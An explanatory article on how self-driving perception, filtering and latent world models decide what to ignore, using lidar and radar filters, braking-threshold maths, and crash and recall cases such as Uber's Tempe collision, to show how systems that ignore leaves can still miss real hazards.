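# Common-sense physical reasoning in self-driving systems: why a system that ignores irrelevant cues can still miss hazards

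## What a driving system must notice and what it can ignore

A self-driving system uses data from a vehicle's sensors to control the steering, accelerator and brakes without a human driver. On a suburban street, its cameras record parked and moving cars, a traffic light, people on the pavement, and trees with leaves moving in the wind. The leaves may well change more than anything else in the picture, since thousands of small surfaces shift position and brightness from one frame to the next. The system should ignore these changes, but the colour of the traffic light, which fills perhaps a few dozen pixels, should strongly affect how the car drives.

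Engineers use the term "ego vehicle" for the vehicle that the system is driving. Here, a hazard is anything that will cause harm unless the ego vehicle changes its speed or path. A distractor is something that changes in the sensor data but should not affect the driving decision, and leaves are the standard example.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) set out a proposal by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for machines that learn how the world works. It used driving as an example. A driver may need to anticipate what the surrounding cars will do, but doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. Meta AI used the leaves again in *V-JEPA* (2024), which announced a network that learns from video. In October 2025, Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* explained that network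 to a general audience with the same example, set on a suburban street. The article warned that a model that treats every pixel as equally important might focus on the motion of the leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light or the positions of nearby cars.

That warning is about the traffic light, and a system that disregards the leaves can still miss the light. It may disregard leaves because it has learned what matters on a road. But it may also do so because it drops whatever is small or whatever it cannot predict, or because it reacts to hardly anything.

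### From the sensors to the brakes

A driving system has to discard some of the data its sensors collect. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports that vehicles typically have six to eight cameras. If eight cameras each take ten pictures a second, with two million pixels per picture and three colour values per pixel, the system receives 480 million numbers a second. Many vehicles add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures speed and works through rain and fog. To control the vehicle, the system needs to output three numbers at any moment: a steering angle, a throttle setting and a brake setting.

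The classical design turns sensor data into driving commands in stages. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead. Detection finds a person in the current frame and draws a box around her. Tracking links that box to the boxes from earlier frames to get her speed and direction. Prediction extends her track a few seconds ahead, often as several possible paths, each with a probability. Planning picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of her, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

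Information can also be lost at every handover between stages. If detection misses the woman, tracking has no data about her. Even if she is detected, the output format may leave out something important. A box with a speed attached, for example, has no field for the fact that she is looking at her phone. Hu and colleagues describe how errors pass from stage to stage, with later stages amplifying the noise in perception, and add that hand-written interfaces and rules tend to fail in unusual scenes.

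An end-to-end planner replaces the cascade with a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. It learns by imitating recorded human driving, by trial and error with rewards, or both. Its output may be a series of points that the vehicle should reach at set times, a profile of speed and curvature, or pedal and steering commands. Because the cascade's tasks now happen inside one network, it is much harder to find the point where information about a pedestrian was lost.

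A vision-language-action model is a planner built on a model pretrained on large quantities of images and text. Hu and colleagues write it as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (sensor data, the vehicle's own speed and steering, perhaps an instruction such as "turn left"), F is the pretrained model, and H is the component that converts F's internal state into an action, a. Such a planner may write out its reasoning before it plans. Some designs do everything in one model, while others use the large model for slow reasoning and a separate, faster planner for driving.

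These designs differ in how relevance is determined. When engineers write a pedestrian detector, they have already decided that pedestrians matter. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recounts how the industry began with many such specialised modules. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models, which let "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". Engineers then don't have to foresee every kind of object, but nobody can read a list of what the model has learned to treat as relevant.

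Self-driving companies disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end systems, which use one network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements, so Waymo adds a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Thirumalai's claim is informed, but he has a commercial interest in it and gave no comparative figures. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo.

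### World models and two kinds of test

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, often given an action by the ego vehicle. In LeCun's proposal, it estimates what perception leaves out about the present and predicts plausible futures. Driving requires both because much of the relevant world is out of sight. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives other drivers' intentions and the road behind obstacles as examples of what an ego vehicle cannot observe exactly.

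Most recent world models for driving work on latent representations, which are lists of numbers into which a neural network compresses its input. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a network that learns to reduce the hundreds or thousands of pixels in a drawing of a cylinder to a handful of numbers for height, width, orientation and location. Whether the network also encodes a scratch on the cylinder depends on whether encoding scratches was useful for its training task.

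With this in hand, the workings of a typical world model take two lines:

- p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) updates the latent state s from the previous state, the last action a and the new observation o.
- p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) predicts the next latent state from the present one and a chosen action.

The system can simulate a manoeuvre by repeating the second step, while another component estimates the reward for each simulated step. If the first step has left the pedestrian out of s, the simulated car will drive through the place where she is standing without a collision.

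LeCun's own design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network that learns to predict latent representations rather than pixels. V-JEPA is its video version. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) applies the approach to driving. It predicts a representation of the ego vehicle's future motion rather than the whole scene, because predicting the whole scene would include "details that need not determine the immediate ego plan". It keeps information about the surrounding scene only if it bears on that motion.

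Researchers test planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, they score a plan against recorded data without carrying it out. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the vehicle being tested. In a closed-loop test, the system carries out its plan, usually in simulation, and the result changes what it sees next.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing matters most when something goes wrong. If a plan brakes for a pedestrian exactly as the recorded human driver did, but half a second later, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h stops about seven metres further on. An open-loop score averaged over thousands of uneventful scenes barely changes, while a closed-loop test may end in a collision. Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better open-loop accuracy does not necessarily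 bring safer closed-loop behaviour.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Averages can hide much more than a late stop. Two measures give a clearer picture. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards the system reacts to, and specificity is the share of harmless situations in which it correctly does not react.

Suppose a test contains 1,010 scenes. In 1,000 of them, leaves blow about and nothing else happens. In the other ten, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. If the car never brakes, it handles every leaf scene correctly, so its specificity is 100%. Its accuracy, the share of all scenes it handles correctly, is 1,000 out of 1,010, or about 99%. But its sensitivity is 0%, because it fails to brake for any of the ten pedestrians.

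Now take a more nervous car, which brakes for all ten pedestrians and also, needlessly, in 50 of the leaf scenes. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 95%, but its accuracy is only 95%. Anyone who ranked the two by accuracy would choose the car that brakes for nobody. The reason is plain from the formula:

accuracy = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × specificity

where h is the share of scenes that contain a hazard. Here h is about 1%, so the whole distance from missing every pedestrian to missing none is worth one percentage point. On real roads h is far smaller.

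Still, 50 of the overcautious car's 60 stops are unnecessary, and stopping for foliage annoys passengers and risks a rear-end collision. A car that braked for everything would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless for transport. Developers therefore have good reason to reduce false alarms. False alarms also show up quickly because harmless scenes are so common, whereas a gap in sensitivity may stay hidden until the car encounters the kind of hazard it misses.

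Regulators have met the same problem in automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its human driver fails to. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation proposed a national standard that included tests with stopped vehicles and pedestrians, as well as "false activation" tests. One false activation test uses a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over holes. The plate reflects radar strongly but poses no danger. The resulting regulation, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), defines both the pedestrian mannequin and the trench plate. A car that braked for everything would pass the pedestrian test but fail the trench plate test, and a car that never braked would do the reverse, so a useful standard needs both. The standard is not yet in force. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the US road safety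 regulator proposed in late November 2026 to move the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031.

### Moving, unpredictable, rare, irrelevant

Leaves move, nobody can predict their motion in detail, and they do not matter. They are an unusually easy distractor because a system could learn to ignore them for any of these reasons and get the right answer. Other things on the road have only some of these properties.

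| | Moving? | Hard to predict? | Rare? | Irrelevant to the driving decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the wind | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A passing cloud | yes | no | no | yes |
| A lorry stopped in the lane | no | no | no | no |
| A child at the kerb, about to run | not yet | yes | no | no |
| A load fallen from a lorry | no | no | yes | no |

A system that judges importance by motion will miss a stopped lorry. The lorry's position is easy to predict, but it is a hazard because it will still be blocking the road two seconds from now. A load that has fallen onto the road is just as still and predictable, but few training recordings will contain one, so a system that learns from data has had little chance to learn that it matters. Rarity is not a reliable sign of danger either, since a hot-air balloon over the rooftops is rare but does not require braking. A simple model could also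 predict a cloud's steady drift, but the prediction would not help a driver.

A child who might run into the road is the difficult case. She matters to the driver because it is uncertain whether and when she will run. The original argument for ignoring leaves is ambiguous about what a system should drop. Meta AI wanted a world model to drop details that are irrelevant to the task, but then described a network whose encoder, the part that produces the latent representation, may drop information that is difficult to predict. Both criteria allow the network to ignore leaves, but the second could also lead it to ignore the child. LeCun's design does not require this, because it can also represent uncertainty with an extra variable that lets the model generate several plausible futures. But a demonstration with leaves cannot show whether a network has learned to drop what is irrelevant or what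 is hard to predict.

### What common sense adds

A driving system needs some knowledge of how the world behaves to tell a child from leaves. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, define common sense as the use of a world model to supply what neither the senses nor memory can provide, including what will happen next. On the road, physical common sense includes expecting hidden objects to persist, so that a cyclist who passes behind a parked van is still assumed to exist and will probably emerge at the other end. It also includes judging weight and solidity from appearance, since an empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size call for different manoeuvres. By Dawid and LeCun's account, human infants grasp object permanence and solidity between their second and sixth months, and begin to understand gravity and inertia at around ten months.

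Drivers also need to use what they see to predict what will happen next, which takes longer to learn. In Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* (2021), a former British driving examiner recalls a lesson on a housing estate in which a ball bounced across the road. The examiner warned the pupil that a child would probably follow, and a boy ran out. This didn't surprise the pupil, but he was astonished when the examiner warned that the boy would run back, which the boy then did, directly in front of the car. The examiner attributed his predictions to a list of likely events he had built up over years of driving. For example, a cyclist who glances over the right shoulder is about to move right, and a parked car is often about to pull out when a pedestrian shuts its passenger door.

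The ball is hard to classify for any scheme that sorts objects into hazards and distractors. It is light and soft, so hitting it would do no harm. A filter that assessed the ball by itself would correctly ignore it, but the system would then lose its only warning of the boy.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar case from a working robotaxi system. A vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lanes past it are clear, so the geometry of the scene gives no reason to stop. Waymo's system handles ordinary driving with a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data. For scenes like this one, it also has a vision-language model, which can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo reports that such models respond too slowly to steer or brake a moving car and, by themselves, don't locate objects well enough.

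## How detection and tracking filter out leaves, bags and other clutter

Before a large model can recognise a burning car, simpler software has already deleted part of the sensor data. Sensors pick up snowflakes, dust, exhaust fumes and overhead signs, and they also produce momentary false readings. The detection and tracking stages filter these out, mostly using simple physical cues. A lidar point with no other points nearby is probably snow, and a radar echo from something stationary is probably part of the scenery. Some hazards produce the same cues, so the filters can remove them too.

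### Isolated points in lidar data

A lidar records its surroundings as a cloud of points, one for each laser pulse that comes back. A wall returns a dense sheet of points, while a snowflake or a falling leaf usually returns a single point with empty air around it. The simplest filter, radius outlier removal, deletes any point that has fewer than a set number of other points within a fixed radius. It keeps leaves that are still on a tree, because the crown returns thousands of points close together. The system has to dismiss those leaves later, based on the tree's position beside the road.

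Laser beams spread apart with distance, so a fixed radius deletes far too much. Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information*, describe an earlier test in snow, where the fixed-radius filter removed all the important information more than 18 metres from the sensor. The usual repair is to let the radius grow with range:

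R = φ × α × √(x² + y²)

Here x and y are the point's horizontal coordinates relative to the sensor, α is the angle between neighbouring beams in radians, and φ is a constant the engineer chooses. Very near the sensor, a minimum radius applies instead.

The gap between neighbouring beams is α times the distance, so φ sets how many gaps the radius spans. *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications* (Cavieres, Cruz and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2025) used a lidar with an α of 0.006134, which makes the gap 6 cm at 10 metres and 31 cm at 50 metres. Suppose φ is 3 and the filter keeps only points with at least four neighbours. A point in the middle of a long wall passes at either distance, because it has three neighbours on each side along its own scan line.

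At 10 metres, each scan line that crosses a 40 cm wide concrete block in the road produces six or seven returns, and the filter keeps most of them. At 50 metres, each line produces only one or two. The search radius has grown to 92 cm, but the area around the block contains only air and the road surface, which many systems set aside first. If a single scan line crosses the block, each of its points has at most one neighbour, and the filter deletes the block. The range-dependent rule makes up for the thinning of points on large surfaces, but not on a solid object smaller than the search radius. A car at 100 km/h covers the 40 metres between these two distances in about 1.4 seconds, and it can't stop in the 10 metres that remain.

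*CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) argues that all filters that use only a point's spatial neighbourhood discard single reflections, which are valuable at higher speeds, and so shorten the sensor's useful range. These filters also fail to remove fog or drizzle when the droplets are dense enough to have many neighbours.

Brightness is a second cue. On the 0 to 255 scale of their lidar, Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues found that dust returns had intensities between 0 and 10, while in one scene almost 88% of the other points were above 8. Low-intensity outlier removal therefore counts neighbours only for faint points, so it keeps a bright object even if the object is isolated. In *Autoware in Construction* (2026), which tested open-source driving software on building sites, traffic cones and a mannequin behind a dust cloud stayed bright, unlike the dust. A worn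 tyre or a person in dark clothing would be a harder test. Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues found that the filter also removed faint points that were not dust beyond about 15 metres. *Autoware in Construction* adds that a single threshold does not work well for a vehicle with several lidars, because their intensity values are not directly comparable.

Recent filters combine these cues. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) sets the threshold from the measured distribution of rain and snow returns at each range. *LIORNet* (Park and Shim, 2026) trains a network on labels generated by software, which counted a point as snow if it was faint, had zero reflectivity, was not on the edge of a structure and had few neighbours. Park and Shim compared the network with older filters on a public set of winter recordings.

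| Filter | Share of snow points deleted | Share of deleted points that were snow |
|---|---|---|
| Range-dependent radius | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| Fixed intensity threshold | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| Adaptive intensity threshold | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| LiSnowNet, an earlier network | 84.2% | 95.1% |
| LIORNet | 92.0% | 67.2% |

LIORNet deleted the most snow, but about a third of the points it deleted were something else. Park and Shim argue that the first column matters more, since walls and road edges remain visible after filtering. That is a fair argument for walls, which have many points, but a distant pedestrian might supply only five of the roughly 65,000 points in a scan from the lidar they use as an example. If the filter deletes all five, neither column changes noticeably.

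Park and Shim give both error rates directly for another setting of the same network, which left 4.2% of the snow in place and deleted 15.7% of the points that were not snow. The two settings differ in a final step that restores every point beyond a certain range, because snow is too faint to register there. Shortening that range from 71 to 20 metres removed somewhat less snow but wrongly deleted far fewer points. It also protects distant objects, for which counting neighbours works worst.

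These figures can't be assumed to hold for other sensors. When Park and Shim ran the filters on their own recordings of snowfall, the range-dependent rule deleted most of the valid points because its radius did not suit the lidar, while the fixed intensity threshold left much of the snow. In one outdoor dust test by Cavieres and colleagues, only 3% of the points that an older filter deleted were dust. Their own network generally worked best when it used both each point's brightness and its displacement since the previous scan, but on two of their test sets every method wrongly deleted many points that were not dust.

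### Stationary objects in radar data

Radar measures speed through the Doppler shift, the change in frequency of the returning wave. From a moving car, everything fixed to the ground appears to move. Its radial speed, meaning its speed along the line between sensor and object, depends only on the car's own speed and on the angle θ between the car's heading and the object:

v_r = −v_ego × cos θ

A negative value means that the object is getting closer. When the self-driving car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a sign straight ahead has a radial speed of −20 m/s, and a parked car 60 degrees to the side has one of −10 m/s. A car in front travelling at 15 m/s has a radial speed of −5 m/s, which clearly distinguishes it from the sign. To isolate moving objects, the filter adds v_ego × cos θ to each measured speed and discards measurements for which the result is close to zero.

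A lorry stopped in the lane has a radial speed of −20 m/s, the same as the bridge above it. Traditional car radar also has poor angular resolution, so it can't easily separate an object in the lane from one beside or above it. *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018) traces the resulting practice of ignoring stationary objects to the first adaptive cruise control systems, which followed the car ahead on motorways. Nearly all the stationary echoes there came from things like trees, signs and bridges, so engineers made the systems discard them all.

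Some recent cars still work this way at high speed. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car approached them at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because of possible false detections at long distances. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which cars using Ford's hands-free driving system hit stationary vehicles on motorways. Neither car recorded any braking before impact. The board concluded that the drivers relied too much on the automation, which makes it hard to say how much Ford's rule contributed.

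The filter can also remove people who are moving. A pedestrian who is 10 degrees off the car's heading and crosses the road at 1.4 m/s has a radial speed over the ground of 1.4 × sin 10°, or 0.24 m/s. According to *SAFERad* (2025), most automotive radars resolve speed in steps of about 0.25 m/s, and engineers need an extra margin for errors in the car's estimate of its own motion. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), which applies the same principle to drones, discards every point below 0.5 m/s as static, a threshold that would also remove this pedestrian.

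*Wireless Networks That See* (2026) examines communication networks that double as radar, and finds that subtracting the constant background removes stationary targets but can leave changing foliage behind. A car's equipment is different, but the physics is similar, so leaves may get through its filters too. To detect stationary obstructions, the paper suggests comparing new measurements with an earlier recording of the same place, so that new objects stand out. A car with a detailed map of its route could use the same method.

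Other recent work separates moving objects from static ones better but does not try to find stationary hazards. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's motion from unprocessed radar data, suppresses everything that matches a static background, and detects moving road users in what is left. It scored 80.8% on average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, 15.7 points above the best comparable method. By design, however, it treats parked vehicles as background. *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) likewise puts waiting vehicles in the same "non-moving" class as walls and false readings.

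Fang and colleagues also describe how fast objects can end up being treated as background. A radar can measure radial speed only within a limited interval, and speeds outside it wrap round to a value inside it. Suppose the interval is 30 m/s wide and the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s. An oncoming car at 30 m/s closes at 50 m/s, which wraps round to the same reading as 20 m/s, the closing speed of a road sign. RaMOD estimates whether each detected object's speed has wrapped, and was right 99.87% of the time. It can do this only for objects that the earlier suppression has left in the data.

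### Waiting for a second look

Clutter that passes these filters is often short-lived, so trackers commonly wait until an object has appeared in several frames before treating it as real. If a random speck has a 10% chance of appearing at a given place in any one frame, it has a one in a thousand chance of appearing there three frames in a row.

The price is distance. The lidar that Cavieres and colleagues used scans ten times a second, so the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. In that time a car travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h and 6.1 metres at 110 km/h. That sounds affordable, but it assumes that the detector finds the object in every frame. If it finds the object with probability q in each frame, and a miss resets the count, the average number of frames until the tracker has k detections in a row is:

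(1 − q^k) / ((1 − q) × q^k)

For three detections and q = 0.9, this gives 3.7 frames. For an object that the detector finds only half the time, it gives 14 frames, or 1.3 seconds from first to last, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres. Practical trackers often relax the rule, for example by accepting three detections out of five. The delay is still longest for objects that are small, dark or half hidden, which a human driver would also notice late. Persistent clutter, such as an exhaust plume over a queue of traffic, still passes the test.

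### How sure the system must be before it brakes

Suppose a pale object about 40 cm across lies in the lane ahead. It is either a plastic bag or a concrete block. Let p be the probability that it is the block, C the cost of hitting the block, and B the cost of braking needlessly for a bag. If the car continues, the expected cost is p × C. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. It should therefore brake when

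p × C > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + C).

If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and hitting the block counts as 200, the system should brake when the probability of a block exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A system that assigns a 98% probability to a bag and 2% to a block should therefore brake, because the expected harm is 4 if it continues and 0.98 if it brakes. Needless hard braking is more dangerous when a lorry is following closely. If its harm rises to 10, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and the same system should continue.

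A detector that passes on only the most likely label, "bag", discards the probability this decision depends on. The formula also makes the choice seem more clear-cut than it usually is, since a car can ease off the accelerator with very little downside and look again from closer up. It can't do so for long, because stopping from 25 m/s (90 km/h) at 7 m/s² takes 45 metres, plus any distance travelled before braking begins. The formula also assumes that braking prevents the collision altogether. When it is too late to prevent it, C should stand for the harm that braking would still avoid, which can be the difference between an injury and a death.

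### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from vehicle data, the SUV's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), and the system kept tracking her until the crash.

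| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
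| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and a typical goal for objects of its class. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions. If the new label was "other", she had no goal either, and the software treated her as static. If the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in. Neither prediction put her in front of the SUV. The evidence that she was walking across the road was in the sequence of positions that the software kept discarding. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

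The SUV was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped by decelerating at roughly 2.7 m/s², well within ordinary braking. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 22 metres away and would have had to decelerate at around 8.5 m/s² to stop in time. Uber had limited both automatic braking, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking could increase.

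When the system detected an emergency, another rule suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while the system verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The SUV travelled nearly 19 metres during that second. By then, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

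The delay makes some sense if most emergency detections are false and an attentive person is ready to brake. Uber relied on such a person, but the system gave no alert when the suppression began, and the operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before that night, but those ordinary trips had given little warning of what would happen when someone crossed in the wrong place.

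Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its factory system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it suggests that prompt braking could have made a large difference even that late. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

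### Braking for nothing

Needless braking, which Uber was trying to prevent, is a real problem. In February 2022, NHTSA began to investigate complaints that Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, about 695,000 vehicles, braked suddenly on open roads. NHTSA closed the case with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), having counted 1,182 reports of its own and 25,731 from Tesla. Typically, a car at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's change in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

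NHTSA identified no collisions. Reports fell sharply after Tesla updated its software in early 2022. There were 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. On 29 June 2026, the agency closed the investigation without requiring any action from Tesla. It cited the low demonstrated hazard but noted that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect.

The case involved thousands of unwanted slowdowns and no identified collision, which suggests that B in the braking threshold is small and supports braking on fairly weak evidence. But these were partial slowdowns, and drivers usually cut them short by pressing the accelerator. An empty robotaxi has no driver to do that, and B would be larger for a full emergency stop in dense traffic. In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining Tesla for the opposite error. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*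 (2026) describes that investigation, which concerns crashes in which Tesla's driving system may have failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance. NHTSA moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

### A pole with a low damage score

The software can also misjudge how much damage a collision would do. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, explains that the perception system could assign a "low damage score" to such a pole. The car had detected an object in its path, but the software rated a collision with it as unlikely to do much damage. Low scores let the car drive through a plastic bag or a pile of leaves, but the car may also hit a solid object if the software gives it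 a low score.

The recall report lists three further conditions for a collision. The pole had to stand within the road boundaries with no mapped hard road edge separating it from the driving surface, it had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be no other objects nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo corrected the software and the map across its whole fleet by 6 June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) later covered 1,212 vehicles with an earlier release of the same generation of software.

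Those conditions explain how the error could stay hidden. A mapped kerb or a rubbish bin beside the pole was enough to keep the car away from it, even if the software rated the pole itself as harmless. Waymo's cars could have passed many utility poles without hitting them before one of the cars pulled over in that alley.

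## How predicting in latent space drops leaves, and what else it drops

Engineers set a filter's radius or speed threshold themselves, but what a neural network leaves out of its latent representation depends largely on its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

World models can predict pixels or latent representations. An encoder E turns frames into latents, and a predictor P estimates the latents of a later frame x′ from those of the frames so far, x. A model that predicts pixels also needs a decoder D to turn latents back into an image.

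- pixel loss = average of ‖D(P(E(x))) − x′‖²
- latent loss = average of ‖P(E(x)) − E(x′)‖²

The symbol ‖…‖² means the sum of the squared differences. In the pixel loss, the target x′ is fixed and contains every leaf, so each misplaced leaf adds to the error. In the latent loss, the target E(x′) is the output of an encoder E that is also being trained. Training can reduce this loss by improving the predictions or by changing E so that E(x′) omits details that are hard to predict.

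*Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses latent prediction for a driving system partly because predicting pixels takes a lot of computation. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to avoid predicting pixels. A pixel loss doesn't distinguish an important object from the rest of the picture, so the object can vanish from the representation.

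### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA learns without labels, and each training step works like this:

1. The software divides a clip into patches, each covering a small square of the picture for a short time, and hides some of them.
2. The encoder turns the visible patches into latents.
3. The predictor takes these latents, together with markers for the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the latents at those positions.
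4. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target latents.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the absolute difference between prediction and target at the hidden positions.

The second encoder has the same design as the first, but the loss does not adjust it directly. Its weights follow those of the first encoder as a moving average:

new target weights = μ × old target weights + (1 − μ) × weights of the first encoder

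If μ is 0.999, for example, the target weights move 0.1% of the way at each step.

The slow second encoder helps prevent collapse, in which both encoders produce the same list of numbers for every clip, whether it shows an empty road or a crash. The predictor could then output that list every time and get zero loss, but the representation would be useless. Training is less likely to collapse because the targets change slowly and the loss can't adjust them directly, although a constant output would still have zero loss.

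In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare designing such safeguards to playing Whac-A-Mole. Besides V-JEPA's approach, they list methods that force the numbers in a latent to be uncorrelated and methods that push the latents of different inputs apart. They argue that each has at least two of four weaknesses, one of which is that a degenerate representation can satisfy it. They propose SIGReg, which pushes the latents towards a distribution that is bell-shaped in every direction. A constant output cannot match that distribution.

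### Leaves, a car ahead and a pedestrian

A small calculation shows how the two losses treat a common distractor, a common road user and a rare hazard. Suppose a model predicts one frame, a second ahead, and each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. The clips contain three things that change independently:

- Leaves cover 100,000 pixels. The brightness of each pixel varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and nothing in the earlier frames predicts how.
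- A car ahead covers 10,000 pixels. If the model ignores its motion, the squared error is 0.04 per pixel. Tracking the car removes 95% of that error.
- A pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels. In one clip out of 10,000 she steps into the road without any earlier sign, and the squared error is then 0.1 per pixel.

The leaves add 100,000 × 0.1² = 1,000 to the pixel loss. The pedestrian adds 200 in the clip where she steps out, or 0.02 averaged over all clips.

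For the latent loss, suppose the encoder can give each feature one number at a fixed scale. The numbers for the leaves and the car each have a variance of 1. The pedestrian's number is 1 if she steps out and 0 otherwise.

| | Pixel loss if the encoder drops it | Pixel loss if the encoder keeps it | Latent loss if the encoder drops it | Latent loss if the encoder keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
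| Car ahead | 400 | 20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Once a pixel model tracks the car, the leaves account for 98% of its remaining loss, and it cannot reduce the loss from them. A latent model can remove 95% of its loss by dropping the leaves. The column of zeros shows that the encoder would get the lowest loss by dropping everything, so a latent model needs a safeguard. If the safeguard requires latents that vary, encoding the car provides that variation with much less loss than encoding the leaves.

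If the encoder keeps all three features, the pedestrian makes up about 0.002% of the pixel loss and 0.01% of the latent loss. Neither share is large enough to push the encoder much toward representing her step into the road. Even if the earlier frames predicted the step perfectly, representing it would reduce the pixel loss by only 0.02. If a latent model drops the step, it is also missing from the target, so the model makes no error in the one clip where it happens. Researchers sometimes use V-JEPA's prediction error as a measure of surprise, but an event that is absent from the latents can't add to that error.

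This result depends on the fixed scale. Some safeguards require every number in the latent to have a variance of about 1, so the pedestrian's number would have to be 100 times as large. Her step would then add 1 to the average loss, as much as the leaves, and there would be stronger pressure in training to drop her. V-JEPA's use of absolute differences doesn't help either, because it favours the median outcome, in which she stays on the pavement.

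The calculation applies only to a step taken without warning. People on pavements are common in driving videos and usually move predictably, so a JEPA probably learns to represent them. A pedestrian's steady walk towards the kerb can also help the predictor anticipate a step into the road.

### The theoretical case for latent prediction

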